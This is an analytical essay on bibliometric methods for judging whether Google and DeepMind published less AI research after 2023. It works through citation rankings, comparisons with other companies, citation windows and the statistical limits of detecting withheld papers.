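An analyst begins by choosing a field and assigning each paper a year. A ranking limited to computer science may leave out the AlphaFold2 paper. The year can be that of the first preprint or the final publication, so a paper posted in October 2022 and presented at ICML in July 2023 could count toward either year. For the dispute about Google, the first preprint is the better choice because its date is closer to the decision to release the work.

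The analyst next chooses a citation window and sorts each year's papers by the citations they received within it. The analyst then keeps the top 100 and uses the listed affiliations to count how many belong to each institution. As with other counts, Google and DeepMind should be combined, with joint papers counted once.

Both published rankings use full counting, but fractional counting can change the result considerably. If Google's staff wrote ten of its 20 papers alone and made up a quarter of the authors on each of the other ten, its score would fall from 20 to 12.5.

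The cut-off at 100 is arbitrary, and papers just above and below it may differ by only a few citations. An analyst should repeat the count for the top 50 and the top 200. If Google's count declines in only one of the three lists, the decline is probably due to the choice of cut-off.

### Google's places in the top 100

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence publishes the AI Index report every year. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* does not rank highly cited papers, and its publication data stop at 2022. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* ranks the 100 most cited AI papers for each year from 2021 to 2023, and the *AI Index Report 2026* adds a ranking for 2024.

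The other ranking comes from Zeta Alpha, which runs a search platform for research papers. *Must read* (Zavrel, 2023) covered 2020 to 2022 and found Google the strongest institution throughout. *Analyzing the homerun year for LLMs* (Parisot and Zavrel, 2024) added 2023, when Google dropped to joint third. The figure of 22 for Google in 2022 comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, whose comment on the list appears in Alibaba Cloud's *统计了近三年引用量最高的 100 篇论文,我们发现……*.

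| Ranking | Part of the company | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | Google, probably with DeepMind | 15 (1st) | 20 (1st) | 8 (joint 1st) | – |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | Google, probably with DeepMind | 15 | 20 | 8 | 7 (joint 1st) |
| Zeta Alpha | Google | – | 22 (1st) | 10, with DeepMind (joint 3rd) | – |
| Zeta Alpha | DeepMind | – | 6 | Included above | – |

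In Stanford's data, Google has ranked first or joint first every year, so its rank doesn't show that its count fell by 60% in 2023. It tied with Tsinghua University that year and with Stanford University in 2024.

Parisot and Zavrel report that Google's count fell by 59%, apparently compared with its average for the previous three years, which would be about 24 papers. They seem to have counted DeepMind separately in those years, so the fall for the whole company was probably larger. In 2022 Google and DeepMind had between 22 and 28 distinct papers in the top 100, depending on how many they wrote together, so the drop to 10 was between 55% and 64%.

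The similar size of the two falls is reassuring because the rankings use different methods. Zeta Alpha dates a paper by its first preprint, while Stanford uses the most recent version. Zeta Alpha collects candidates from its own platform and from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and sorts them by citations on Google Scholar. Stanford's 2025 edition starts with the 150 most cited papers of each year in OpenAlex and cuts these to 100 after a review that also draws on Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar. The main text of the 2026 edition mentions only OpenAlex.

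Stanford's shortlist could put DeepMind at a disadvantage. Cottier and colleagues found that Semantic Scholar's citation counts were 3.6 times as high as OpenAlex's for DeepMind's papers, but only 2.1 times as high for Google's and 2.0 times as high for Microsoft's. A DeepMind paper could miss the shortlist of 150 because OpenAlex was missing most of its citations, and checking the shortlisted papers against Google Scholar wouldn't add it.

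The 2026 edition repeats the earlier figures for Google exactly, so Stanford probably added 2024 without re-ranking the other years. Zeta Alpha's lists can contain small mistakes. Five days after publishing the 2022 ranking, Zavrel added two missing papers, including a Google paper on abilities that appear only in larger language models. A difference of one or two papers in either ranking means very little.

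### Why Google's count fell

Chance could explain the drop from 2022 to 2023 but not the whole pattern. Google had 20 papers in Stanford's list for 2022 and 8 in the list for 2023. If it had been equally likely to place papers in either year, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The evidence is stronger over two-year periods. Google had 35 papers in the lists for 2021 and 2022 and 15 in those for 2023 and 2024, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

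Growth elsewhere is a more serious possibility. The list always has 100 places, so Google can lose some of them without publishing any less, provided that others publish more work of the same standard:

expected places = 100 × Google's top papers ÷ (Google's top papers + everyone else's)

According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, the world produced more than 242,000 AI publications in 2023, 19.7% more than in 2022. Suppose Google produced 20 papers of top-100 quality in both years, while everyone else's total grew by a fifth, from 80 to 96. Google's expected number of papers in the top 100 would fall from 20 to about 17 (100 × 20 ÷ 116). For it to fall to 8, everyone else would have had to produce about 230 such papers, nearly three times as many as the year before.

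AI research as a whole therefore grew much too slowly to explain the fall, but the top 100 doesn't represent AI research as a whole. Parisot and Zavrel found that 83 of the 100 papers for 2023 were about large language models, the subject in which output had grown fastest. Google's share of language-model papers on arXiv fell from 6.7% to 3.8% in 2023, even though its monthly output was well above its earlier average. If its number of papers in the top 100 had fallen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 20 in 2022 to about 11 in 2023. The actual number was 8, and chance could explain the difference.

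This comparison is rough, because the earlier share covers five years and not all of Google's 20 papers were about language models. But it suggests that the top 100 may largely repeat the finding from the arXiv data that Google's output grew more slowly than the field's. It would be a mistake to treat the two falls as separate evidence for secrecy.

Papers can also be highly cited for reasons other than important findings, such as releasing a model that others can use. The three most cited papers of 2023 in Zeta Alpha's list all came from Meta, and described two generations of its Llama language models and a model that outlines objects in images. Meta let researchers download these models, and people who built on them usually cited the paper. If Google published an equally detailed paper but used the model only in its own products, the paper would probably receive fewer citations. Google's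 count in the top 100 could therefore fall because it released fewer models for others to use, even if its policy on publishing papers stayed the same.

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 ranked fourth in 2023, with 3,384 citations, although it left out the model's size and how OpenAI had trained it. A Microsoft study that tested OpenAI's model ranked eighth. Researchers may cite a paper often because the product it covers is famous.

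Nine of Zeta Alpha's ten most cited papers for 2023 appeared on arXiv between late January and mid-May. A yearly list favours papers from the first months of the year because they have had longest to collect citations, so the 2023 list mostly covers work that authors were finishing just before or soon after Google announced its rule. The rule could have kept some papers off the list, but a move to product work could hardly have affected the list so soon. Stanford's figure of 7 for 2024 is more useful because it covers a full year under the rule and shows that Google's count didn't recover.

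Two further checks would help to separate withholding from crowding. One is to calculate what Zeta Alpha calls a conversion rate:

conversion rate = Google's papers in the top 100 ÷ all of Google's papers

Crowding and withholding would both lower this rate, but crowding should affect papers on language models far more than papers on subjects such as robotics or privacy. An analyst could compare the rate by subject, using a longer list so that each subject has enough papers. If Google's rate fell just as much in uncrowded subjects, crowding would be a poor explanation. The subject on which DeepMind's scientists alleged the tightest restrictions is also the most crowded, so either crowding or withholding could explain a fall in that subject alone.

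An analyst can also look up the people who wrote Google's 35 papers from 2021 and 2022, to see where they worked in 2024 and whether they were still publishing. If most had left for other companies, their departure would explain more of Google's lost places in the ranking than refusals to let researchers publish. If most had stayed but stopped publishing, vetting or a move to product work would be the more likely explanation.

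### How one paper can dominate a citation total

Some analysts add up citations instead of counting papers in a top 100. This uses more information, but a single paper can determine the result. Science|Business' *Google’s DeepMind leads European scoreboard in AI citations* (2024) reports that DeepMind-led AI articles published between 2020 and 2024 had 15,213 citations in Web of Science, more than the next seven European institutions combined. The Max Planck Society and King's College London came next, each with just over 3,000.

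Science|Business attributes DeepMind's lead mainly to the AlphaFold2 paper of 2021, but gives no separate count for it. The calculation without that paper would be:

remaining citations = 15,213 − citations of the AlphaFold2 paper

The nearest available figure is from Zavrel, who found 8,965 citations on Google Scholar in March 2023. Subtracting that from DeepMind's total would leave 6,248, but the result isn't reliable. Google Scholar covers more kinds of document than Web of Science, so its count may be too high, but the paper also had another 15 months to collect citations before Science|Business published its total. If the paper had about 12,000 citations in Web of Science by then, DeepMind's other articles had about 3,200 between them, roughly as many as the Max Planck Society's. DeepMind's large lead could therefore come almost entirely from one paper. Anyone with access to Web of Science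 can look up the missing number.

The total is a poor guide to DeepMind's openness. Biologists will keep citing AlphaFold2 for years, whatever DeepMind publishes about language models. Web of Science also covers journals better than AI conferences, so it misses much of the work that competitors would most like to see.

A top-100 ranking counts each paper once, so AlphaFold2 counts the same as the fifth paper on Zeta Alpha's list for 2021, even though it had more than seven times as many citations. This makes the ranking more stable than a citation total, but it ignores how much more influential one paper may be than another. An analyst who prefers totals should report them with and without the most cited paper, or use the median, which a single outlier hardly affects.

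### Citations per author

Citation totals also favour large companies. For each year from 2010 to 2023, Cottier and colleagues divided each company's citations by the number of people who had published for it that year, and then averaged the results. DeepMind received 47 citations per author and Microsoft 26. The average DeepMind paper had 91 citations, compared with 43 for the rest of Google and 23 for Microsoft.

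These averages are also sensitive to outliers. DeepMind has 755 papers in the dataset, so one paper with 9,000 citations would account for 12 of its 91 citations per paper. In the rest of Google, which has 10,094 papers, the same paper would add less than one citation per paper.

Missing papers can have an even larger effect. When Cottier and colleagues restored 82 missing OpenAI papers, the company's total citations rose from about 13,000 to 20,000, but its citations per author fell from 163 to 96 because the average number of authors a year nearly doubled, from 16 to 31. OpenAlex also failed to link many DeepMind papers, and nobody corrected this, so DeepMind's figure of 47 citations per author could be much too high or too low. OpenAlex's low citation counts reduce that figure. Multiplying each company's figure by the ratio of its Semantic Scholar citations to its OpenAlex citations gives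 about 169 citations per author for DeepMind and about 52 for Microsoft. DeepMind's figure is then more than 3 times Microsoft's, instead of 1.8 times.

DeepMind was unusually influential for its size before the merger, but the average ends in June 2023, so it can serve only as a baseline. To extend it to later years, the analyst would have to calculate a new baseline for DeepMind and Brain together, because Google DeepMind includes Brain's researchers, whose papers Cottier and colleagues counted under Google.

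### How long to wait for citations

An analyst who counts all the citations a company receives in a given year, whatever the age of the papers, can miss a decline in its publishing for years. Suppose the papers a company publishes each year receive 500 citations in the year they appear, 1,500 in the second year, 2,000 in the third, 1,500 in the fourth and none after that. Suppose also that from January 2023 the company publishes half as many papers of the same quality.

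| Year | Papers published | Citations received | Change in citations since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 5,500 | – |
| 2023 | 50 | 5,250 | −5% |
| 2024 | 50 | 4,500 | −18% |
| 2025 | 50 | 3,500 | −36% |
| 2026 | 50 | 2,750 | −50% |

The company halved its output at once, but its citations don't fall by half until 2026. Most of its 2024 citations went to papers from 2021 and 2022. A decline in Google's output would take even longer to show in its citations, because researchers still cite its 2017 transformer paper.

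Even if an analyst groups citations by year of publication, recent papers need time to accumulate them. Cottier and colleagues counted citations in the year of publication and the three following years. This was a compromise, because a longer window gives papers more time to have an impact but leaves fewer years to compare. Their data ended in June 2023, so papers from 2020 onwards didn't get the full period. Zeta Alpha instead counted all the citations each paper had accumulated by the day it collected them.

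| Source | Citations counted | Time for a paper from early January | Time for a paper from late December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, main results | Publication year and next three | Almost 4 years | Just over 3 years |
| Cottier and colleagues, shorter test | Publication year and next one | Almost 2 years | Just over 1 year |
| Zavrel, papers from 2022 | Up to about 2 March 2023 | 14 months | 2 months |
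| Parisot and Zavrel, papers from 2023 | Up to 20 September 2024 | Over 20 months | Under 9 months |

In the 2022 list, a paper from early January had about seven times as long to attract citations as one from late December, and one paper made the list with only 44. The 2023 list gave papers at least six more months, so the two aren't strictly comparable. If well-known companies attract citations fastest, the early count in 2023 inflated Google's total for 2022 and made the later fall look steeper. Stanford counted citations for 2022 at least a year and a half later than Zeta Alpha and found 20 Google papers, compared with Zeta Alpha's 22 to 28 for Google and DeepMind. That is consistent with an early advantage that faded, although other differences in method could also explain it.

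Lists of the most cited recent papers change quickly. Leiter, Belouadi and colleagues (2024) covered papers from January 2023 to September 2024 in a later report in the same quarterly series as Zhang and colleagues' study of influential AI preprints. Of the 40 most cited papers in the later report, 45% were new to the list since the previous report eight months earlier. Some had come out since then, and others had overtaken older papers.

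A shorter citation window doesn't necessarily spoil a comparison between companies. When Cottier and colleagues counted citations from only the publication year and the next one, the same five companies had the most citations. But companies' citations per author ranged from roughly 2 to 20, instead of 5 to 100, so figures from different windows aren't comparable.

For Google, the most useful new ranking would count the citations each paper receives in the 12 months after its first preprint. In December 2026, this ranking would cover papers posted up to December 2025, including the eight months after the Financial Times described DeepMind's embargo. It would also remove the advantage of papers posted early in the year. The analyst would need the date of each citation and could estimate it from the date of the citing paper.

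The list should also be longer than 100. Google has about 8 papers a year on it, so chance alone would typically move its count by about 3, or 35%. If Google had 80 papers in a top 1,000, chance would move the count by about 9, or 11%. A fixed percentage of each year's publications would be better still. Google would then no longer lose places just because the field grew, although it could still lose them if other institutions' papers improved. Based on Stanford's totals, the top 0.5% of AI publications contained about 1,010 papers in 2022, 1,210 in 2023 and 1,290 in 2024.

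## Separate a change at Google from a change across industry

Google's share of language-model papers on arXiv and its number of highly cited papers both fell in 2023, the year it tightened its publication rules, but the timing doesn't show that the rules caused either fall. Other large technology companies faced the same competition from ChatGPT and the same rush of researchers into language models, and they were cutting jobs at about the same time. If their publishing fell as much as Google's, rules that only Google adopted are a poor explanation for the fall.

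### How to compare Google with other companies

The standard method is called difference-in-differences. An analyst measures the change at Google and the change at similar companies over the same period, and attributes only the difference to something specific to Google. For publication shares, the calculation is:

expected share = Google's earlier share × (other companies' later share ÷ their earlier share)

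gap = expected share − Google's actual later share

The method assumes that, without its own policy, Google would have changed at the same rate as other companies. An analyst can partly check this by looking at earlier years. If Google's share was already falling faster than Microsoft's in 2021, a gap in 2023 may only continue that trend.

It also assumes that the other companies had no similar policy, which is harder to believe, because ChatGPT gave all of them a reason to protect their best work. If Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had all begun to withhold the same proportion of their papers, the gap would be zero, even though secrecy had reduced all four companies' output. The gap therefore measures how Google differed from the others, which may be more or less than the effect of secrecy. Movva and colleagues suspected that large companies across the industry were giving basic research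 a lower priority or keeping more of it secret, but said that their analysis could show only how publishing had changed, not why.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Movva and colleagues give each company's share of language-model papers on arXiv for 2018–2022 and for 2023 up to 7 September. The last two columns of the table apply each company's change to Google's earlier share of 6.7% and show how much of Google's 2.9-point fall that change leaves unexplained.

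| Company | 2018–2022 | 2023 | Relative change | Google's expected share in 2023 | Part of Google's fall left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6.7% | 3.8% | −43% | – | – |
| Microsoft | 6.8% | 5.4% | −21% | 5.3% | 52% |
| Amazon | 3.0% | 1.9% | −37% | 4.2% | 15% |
| Meta | 2.9% | 1.9% | −34% | 4.4% | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together | 12.7% | 9.2% | −28% | 4.9% | 36% |

About a third of Google's fall is specific to Google when compared with the other three companies combined. That third is roughly one percentage point, or 68 papers in just over eight months. The combined row counts a paper twice if it has authors from two of the companies, but this hardly matters because only 104 papers in the whole collection have authors from more than one company.

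The other companies' shares fell while their output rose, as happened at Google. In 2023, Microsoft posted about 3.5 times as many papers a month as it had averaged from 2018 to 2022. The increase was 2.9 times for Meta, 2.8 times for Amazon and 2.5 times for Google.

Relative changes are a fairer comparison than percentage points because the companies started from such different levels. Meta started at only 2.9%, so it would have had to stop publishing altogether to match Google's fall of 2.9 points. The other companies lost an average of 1.2 points, so measuring in points makes Google's fall look more unusual and would leave 60% of it unexplained.

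Another problem is that Amazon's and Meta's shares for 2023 each represent only about 122 papers, so chance could explain why their rates of decline differ from Google's. If Google and Amazon had the same underlying rate of decline, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 40% of the time. For Google and Meta, it would do so just over 25% of the time. Only the difference between Google and Microsoft is too large to attribute to chance, which would produce one at least that large less than 0.1% of the time.

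The estimate therefore depends heavily on Microsoft. Without it, the remaining part of the fall drops from 36% to 18%. But Microsoft may not be a good comparison. Movva and colleagues found that it was the only one of the 20 most prolific institutions that often worked with both American and Chinese universities. Chinese universities were increasing their output quickly, and under full counting every paper they wrote with Microsoft also counted as a Microsoft paper. That could have protected Microsoft's share without making it more open than Google. Fractional counting would show how much difference this made.

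Meta is in some ways the most informative comparison because its policy was fairly open. In 2023 it let researchers download its Llama models and published papers describing them, yet its share of language-model papers still fell by a third. Meta may have been restricting other work, but a fall that large suggests that much of Google's could have happened without a new rule.

The merger of Brain and DeepMind could also have created a false gap, because Movva and colleagues counted DeepMind separately from Google. If former Brain staff wrote 68 papers under DeepMind email addresses in 2023, counting those papers as Google's would close the gap with the other three.

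Even with perfect data, three comparison companies are too few. If the four companies differed only by luck, Google would have the largest fall one time in four. The dataset has 41 companies with at least ten papers each, so an analyst could calculate the relative change for all of them and see where Google ranks. The changes for companies with only ten or twenty papers would vary widely by chance, so a higher minimum would be sensible, perhaps 50 papers before 2023.

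### How much university growth explains

Academic papers on language models outnumbered company papers by 2.3 to 1 before 2023 and by 3.3 to 1 in 2023. Movva and colleagues found that the ten universities and research institutes with the largest increases were all in China, Hong Kong, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. Together they rose from 9.1% of papers to 16.4%, and Zhejiang University alone rose from 0.9% to 2.1%.

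These gains explain only about a fifth of Google's fall. As the ten grew, the share left for everyone else shrank from 90.9% to 83.6%, a relative drop of 8%. If Google's share had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have gone from 6.7% to 6.2%. The calculation is approximate because some papers have authors from both groups.

Growth in Asia didn't lower every established institution's share by the same amount. The combined share of the top ten American universities fell only from 18.8% to 18.0%, a drop of 4%, but the University of Washington's fell from 2.6% to 1.7%, a drop of 35%, slightly more than Meta's. Secrecy is an unlikely cause because a university has no product to protect, although Washington often works with companies and may have lost some papers because those companies were publishing less. A drop of about a third at a single institution therefore doesn't by itself show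 a new policy.

A change in research topics probably hurt companies more than universities. Company papers were two to three times as likely as academic ones to be about methods, such as ways to make models more efficient, while academic papers were three times as likely to be about applications and benchmarks. After ChatGPT's release, applications were among the fastest-growing topics.

An invented company shows how large this effect can be. Suppose it writes 10% of papers on methods and 2% of papers on applications, both before and after ChatGPT. If methods go from 60% of all papers to 30%, its total share changes as follows:

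before: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

after: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

The company's share has fallen by 35%, although it is as active as ever in both subjects. To remove the effect of subject mix from the real data, an analyst can calculate each company's share within each of the 40 topics that Movva and colleagues assigned, then combine those shares using the same topic weights for both periods. If this shrinks Google's fall much more than Microsoft's, subject mix explains part of the gap between the two falls.

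### Evidence that the decline began before ChatGPT

Movva and colleagues thought industry's decline was specific to language-model research in 2023, because earlier studies had found companies becoming more prominent in AI. Two later studies suggest that companies were already becoming less prominent across AI.

The larger one comes from *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026). They collected 56,800 papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS for 2014 to 2024, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to classify each one by whether any author worked for a company. The model got affiliation right for 95.6% of 160 papers they had labelled by hand. Among the 92% of papers that reported experiments or other empirical work, the share with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined noticeably.

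All five 2022 conferences took submissions before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have started this decline, though it may have made it steeper. The paper plots the yearly shares but doesn't break them down by company, so Google's share could have declined earlier or later than those of other companies.

Coakley and colleagues also write that companies are publishing fewer papers, but a falling share doesn't show that. The five conferences grew from 6,616 papers in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024, so the number of company papers fell only if their share dropped by more than 45%. If the share had gone from 30% to 20%, for example, the number of company papers would still have risen from about 1,985 to 2,405.

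They mainly studied how well researchers document their experiments, such as by sharing code or describing their hardware. From 2018 on, papers with company authors did better than purely academic ones on more of these measures. One explanation they offer is that companies now mostly submit work that no longer gives them a competitive edge, so they have little reason to hide the details. If so, a company could document its published papers better while becoming more selective about what it publishes.

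Their data runs to 2024, so it could provide the comparison that the arXiv study lacks. They had the model quote the text behind each answer, and they have released the answers and quotations. Searching the quotations about affiliation for "Google", "DeepMind", "Microsoft", "Amazon" and "Meta" might produce a yearly series for each company with little work. The model may have quoted only one of several affiliations on a paper, so an analyst should check a sample against the papers before relying on the totals.

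The other study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), measures company funding rather than employment. It covers 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and uses Scopus records of the funders thanked in papers' acknowledgements. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. "Big Tech" in the title is misleading, since the study counts any funder that is neither public nor non-profit.

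This study is weaker evidence about Google's own publishing because company researchers seldom thank their employer for funding a paper. It probably captures company grants to universities better than work done inside companies. If Google had stopped its own staff from publishing but kept paying for university research, the figure might hardly have changed. The study also omits NeurIPS, which wasn't in the version of Scopus it used, and it misses some funding because authors sometimes forget to mention a funder.

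Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may have moved from conferences to cheaper and faster outlets such as arXiv, where Meta released its LLaMA paper. That may be true of some papers, but it can't explain why companies then lost share on arXiv too. Gnewuch and Ruas also mention cost-cutting, which could have reduced grants in 2022 but would have had little effect on the 2021 papers, because authors had mostly written those earlier.

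The decline was gradual. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share fell 14% in relative terms from 2020 to 2022. At the same rate, it would have been about 20% below its 2020 level in 2023 without any new policy. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together lost 33% of their share of language-model papers, though that figure compares 2023 with a five-year average and covers a narrower subject. An existing downward trend could therefore account for much of the fall in 2023, but probably not all of it.

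In a smaller study that fits the same pattern, Yamauchi and Katsurai found that joint work between companies and universities at AAAI and IJCAI cooled in 2022 and 2023, after a surge around 2020. Some of this may reflect the size of the conferences, since AAAI shrank from 1,654 papers in 2021 to 1,319 in 2022, according to counts by Coakley and colleagues. Google has never had many papers at either conference. Figures from Google's website for 2019 to 2021 also suggest an early slowdown but are too incomplete to confirm one.

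### Layoffs, product work and departures

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each announced at least 10,000 job cuts between November 2022 and January 2023. Alphabet's 12,000 were about 6% of its workforce. If Alphabet cut researchers at the same rate and those who stayed were as productive as before, Google's output would have fallen by about 6%. Google's actual share was 3.8%, compared with an expected 4.9%. To explain that gap, Google would have needed 22% fewer researchers than if it had kept pace with the other three companies.

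Layoffs are also a poor explanation for why Google's share of language-model papers fell more than Meta's. Meta's first round alone removed about 13% of its staff, twice Alphabet's proportion. But none of these figures shows how many researchers lost their jobs, and a company could have protected its AI laboratories while cutting elsewhere.

Moving researchers to product work is a more plausible cause of a lasting decline. Its effect is slow to appear, so it can explain low counts in 2024 and 2025 better than a fall in the first eight months of 2023. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were also building products around language models, so comparing Google with them removes part of the effect. If Google moved a larger proportion of its researchers than they did, the rest of the effect would appear as a gap between Google and the other companies, just as the effect of a stricter publication rule would.

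The departures from Google DeepMind in 2026 came too late to explain any of the published trends. They can't explain Google's apparently low count at ICLR 2026 either, because authors submitted those papers in September 2025. NeurIPS 2026, which takes submissions in the spring, is the first of the three main conferences where they could have much effect. Earlier departures may matter more, but the 13 AlphaFold2 authors who have left the company are a poor guide to departures across the laboratory, because rivals were probably especially keen to hire them.

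An analyst can look for the effect of departures by checking where everyone who published from Google in 2021 was publishing in 2024, then doing the same for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. If Google's authors were more likely than the other companies' authors to be publishing from a different institution, departures explain some of the gap. Authors who stopped publishing are harder to interpret, because they may still be at Google, working on products or waiting for approval to publish, or they may have joined a start-up that seldom publishes.

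Start-ups publish far less than Google. Movva and colleagues found only 21 language-model papers from OpenAI in more than five and a half years, compared with an estimated 950 from Google, though OpenAI's papers were on average in the 90th percentile for citations. The gap is smaller in the count of generative-AI papers up to March 2025, where Google had about 15 times as many papers as either OpenAI or Anthropic. Google was much larger than either start-up, so these totals don't show that its researchers were freer to publish. They suggest that when someone moves from Google to OpenAI, much of their later work may go unpublished. Google's count then falls even if its publication rules stay the same.

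Staff numbers would help separate these causes, but Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta don't regularly report how many AI researchers they employ. The best substitute may be a count based on employment dates in OpenReview profiles because, unlike a count of authors, it can include researchers whose papers Google blocks. This method would miss people who have never used OpenReview, and would count some who left without updating their profiles.

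With such a count, an analyst could divide a change in output into two parts:

change in papers = change in researchers × change in papers per researcher

Suppose OpenReview lists 2,000 Google researchers in 2022 and 1,800 in 2024, while the company's papers fall from 1,000 to 810. The number of researchers falls by 10%, and so does the number of papers per researcher, from 0.50 to 0.45. The two declines would contribute equally to the 19% fall in papers. If papers per researcher fell by a similar amount at Microsoft and Meta, the decline in papers per researcher at Google would be only weak evidence of a stricter publication policy there.

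## Check whether a count could reveal withheld research

Withheld work is research that a company finishes to a publishable standard but then delays, strips of detail or never releases. It can show up in a count only as missing papers, so a fall in Google's output would be only indirect evidence of withholding, even if other companies' output didn't fall. If few papers are missing, the gap is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between years.

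### How many papers have to be missing

Take an invented company that publishes 600 papers in a typical year. Suppose its yearly counts vary as in a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average:

one year: √600 ≈ 24.5 papers

difference between two years: √(600 + 600) ≈ 34.6 papers

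About 95% of differences due to chance alone fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, which here is 68 papers, or about 11% of the total. Any smaller fall could be luck.

Now suppose the company starts withholding 30 frontier papers a year, meaning papers that bear directly on building the most capable models. Its expected total drops from 600 to 570. An analyst who treats only a drop of more than 68 papers as evidence would notice the change about 13% of the time. The analyst would have an 80% chance of noticing if the company withheld about 96 papers a year, or 16% of its output.

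Averaging over several years lowers the threshold, but slowly. With three years before the change and three after, it drops to 39 papers, still more than 30. Lowering it to about 30 takes five years on each side, and no large AI laboratory has had a steady output for ten years. Real counts also tend to vary more than Poisson counts would, since one missed deadline or one large team can affect dozens of papers at once. If the standard deviation were 50% larger, the threshold for comparing two single years would be about 102 papers.

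Counting a narrower group of papers helps more, provided that all 30 withheld papers would have belonged to it.

| Papers counted in a typical year | Fall that could be luck | Chance of noticing 30 withheld papers |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Up to 68 (11%) | 13% |
| 200 | Up to 39 (20%) | 32% |
| 100 | Up to 28 (28%) | 57% |
| 50 | Up to 20 (39%) | 89% |

An analyst who could identify the 50 or 100 papers closest to frontier work would therefore have a reasonable chance of seeing the change, but it is difficult to choose them the same way every year.

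### Why a limited embargo disappears from the totals

An embargo on only some papers is hard to see even in its first year. Suppose the same company holds 60 of its 600 papers a year for six months each, starting in January, and finishes them at an even rate. The number that slip out of the first year is:

papers affected per year × delay in years = 60 × 0.5 = 30

| | Papers finished | Arriving from the year before | Slipping into the next year | Papers released |
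|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the embargo | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| First year | 600 | 0 | 30 | 570 |
| Second year | 600 | 30 | 30 | 600 |
| Year the embargo ends | 600 | 30 | 0 | 630 |

The first-year dip is less than half of what chance could produce. Monthly figures don't make it any easier to detect. The company's output drops from 50 papers a month to 45 for half a year, so it publishes 270 papers instead of 300, but chance could change a six-month total by up to 48 from one year to the next. The embargo reported at DeepMind covered only some sensitive papers on generative AI, so it would probably have caused a similarly small dip.

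A delay can also keep a paper from ever being published, because the authors may abandon it if a rival publishes the same result during those six months. But a few abandoned papers a year would not be noticeable in a count either.

### Why content matters more than number

A company can also hold back results without publishing fewer papers. It can publish a paper late, publish it on time without the details a competitor would need, or keep an important result internal and let the same researchers write about a safer topic.

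Google's model reports each add one to a count of preprints, though they vary in how much they disclose. Its 2022 paper on the PaLM language model disclosed that PaLM had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Google has also published a technical report on Gemini 2.5, but it hasn't disclosed that model's size.

Several other measures come closer to the content of the research.

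| Measure | What it could detect | What could mislead the analyst | Has anyone applied it to Google? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mix | A fall in papers on frontier work | Missing data, changing vocabulary, staff moving to products | Partly |
| Disclosure scores | Details that Google leaves out | Changes in the questions, effort spent on answering them | Yes, since 2023 |
| Adopted innovations | Fewer useful ideas released | Old ideas still in use, undocumented models | Yes, up to June 2023 |
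| Delay before release | Embargoes and slow approval | Authors who update old drafts | Only to documents on one model |
| Authors who stop publishing | Blocked or secret work | Departures and product work | Not systematically |
| Later disclosures | Particular withheld results | Secrets that haven't come out yet | Only in individual cases |

### Topic mix

Sorting papers by subject can reveal a decline in frontier work that a steady total hides, so it suits the allegation about DeepMind.

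An outsider can count only the papers that a company chose to publish. If a laboratory finishes 100 papers on safety, 200 on science and 100 on improving language models, and publishes them all, safety makes up 25% of its published papers. If it does exactly the same work the next year but withholds 80 of the language-model papers, safety rises to 31% (100 ÷ 320), and an outsider could easily conclude that the laboratory had begun to take safety more seriously. The published mix is least reliable for work on language-model capabilities, which companies have the strongest commercial reason to withhold.

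This problem is worse when comparing DeepMind with OpenAI or Anthropic, because DeepMind does a lot of scientific research, such as predicting protein structures, that it can publish without helping anyone build a better chatbot. Language models would probably make up a smaller share of its papers than of its rivals' even if all three companies had the same publication rules.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* is the study that comes closest to a test. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers took most of the papers from OpenAlex and added others from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. They used OpenAI's models to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects. They found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (making models behave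 as their developers intend) and on testing models before release, while their attention to bias declined.

The study also charts each institution's papers by year, using fractional counting. This appears to be the only published yearly series on Google's generative-AI papers that continues past the merger. Leaving aside Meta, the steepest fall between 2023 and 2024 is at Google DeepMind, which in this study includes the rest of Google. The researchers suggest that it may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons, and that its change from a pure research laboratory to the developer of Gemini probably contributed to the fall.

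Google's fall is consistent with the scientists' account, but the chart also shows notable falls at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington. The number of preprints in arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose by 51% in 2024, and it is hard to believe that three leading universities wrote fewer papers on generative AI while the field was growing so fast. More likely, when the researchers collected their data in 2025, OpenAlex had not yet listed many of the 2024 papers or had not linked them to the right institutions. If so, part of Google's fall is probably not real either.

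The study's count for Meta also looks too low. It credits the company with only 64 papers in more than five years, after dividing credit among authors. Yet the shares that Movva and colleagues reported imply that Meta posted about 122 papers on language models in just over eight months of 2023. Dividing credit could hardly explain such a large gap, so the dataset must lack many of Meta's papers. The study's totals are inconsistent too. One table gives the five companies 1,527 papers after adjusting for authorship, and another gives them 1,272.

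The keywords could have added to Google's fall. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "LLM", "transformer" and "BERT", but not for "Gemini" or "diffusion", a common method for generating images. Fewer papers mention Google's BERT as newer models replace it.

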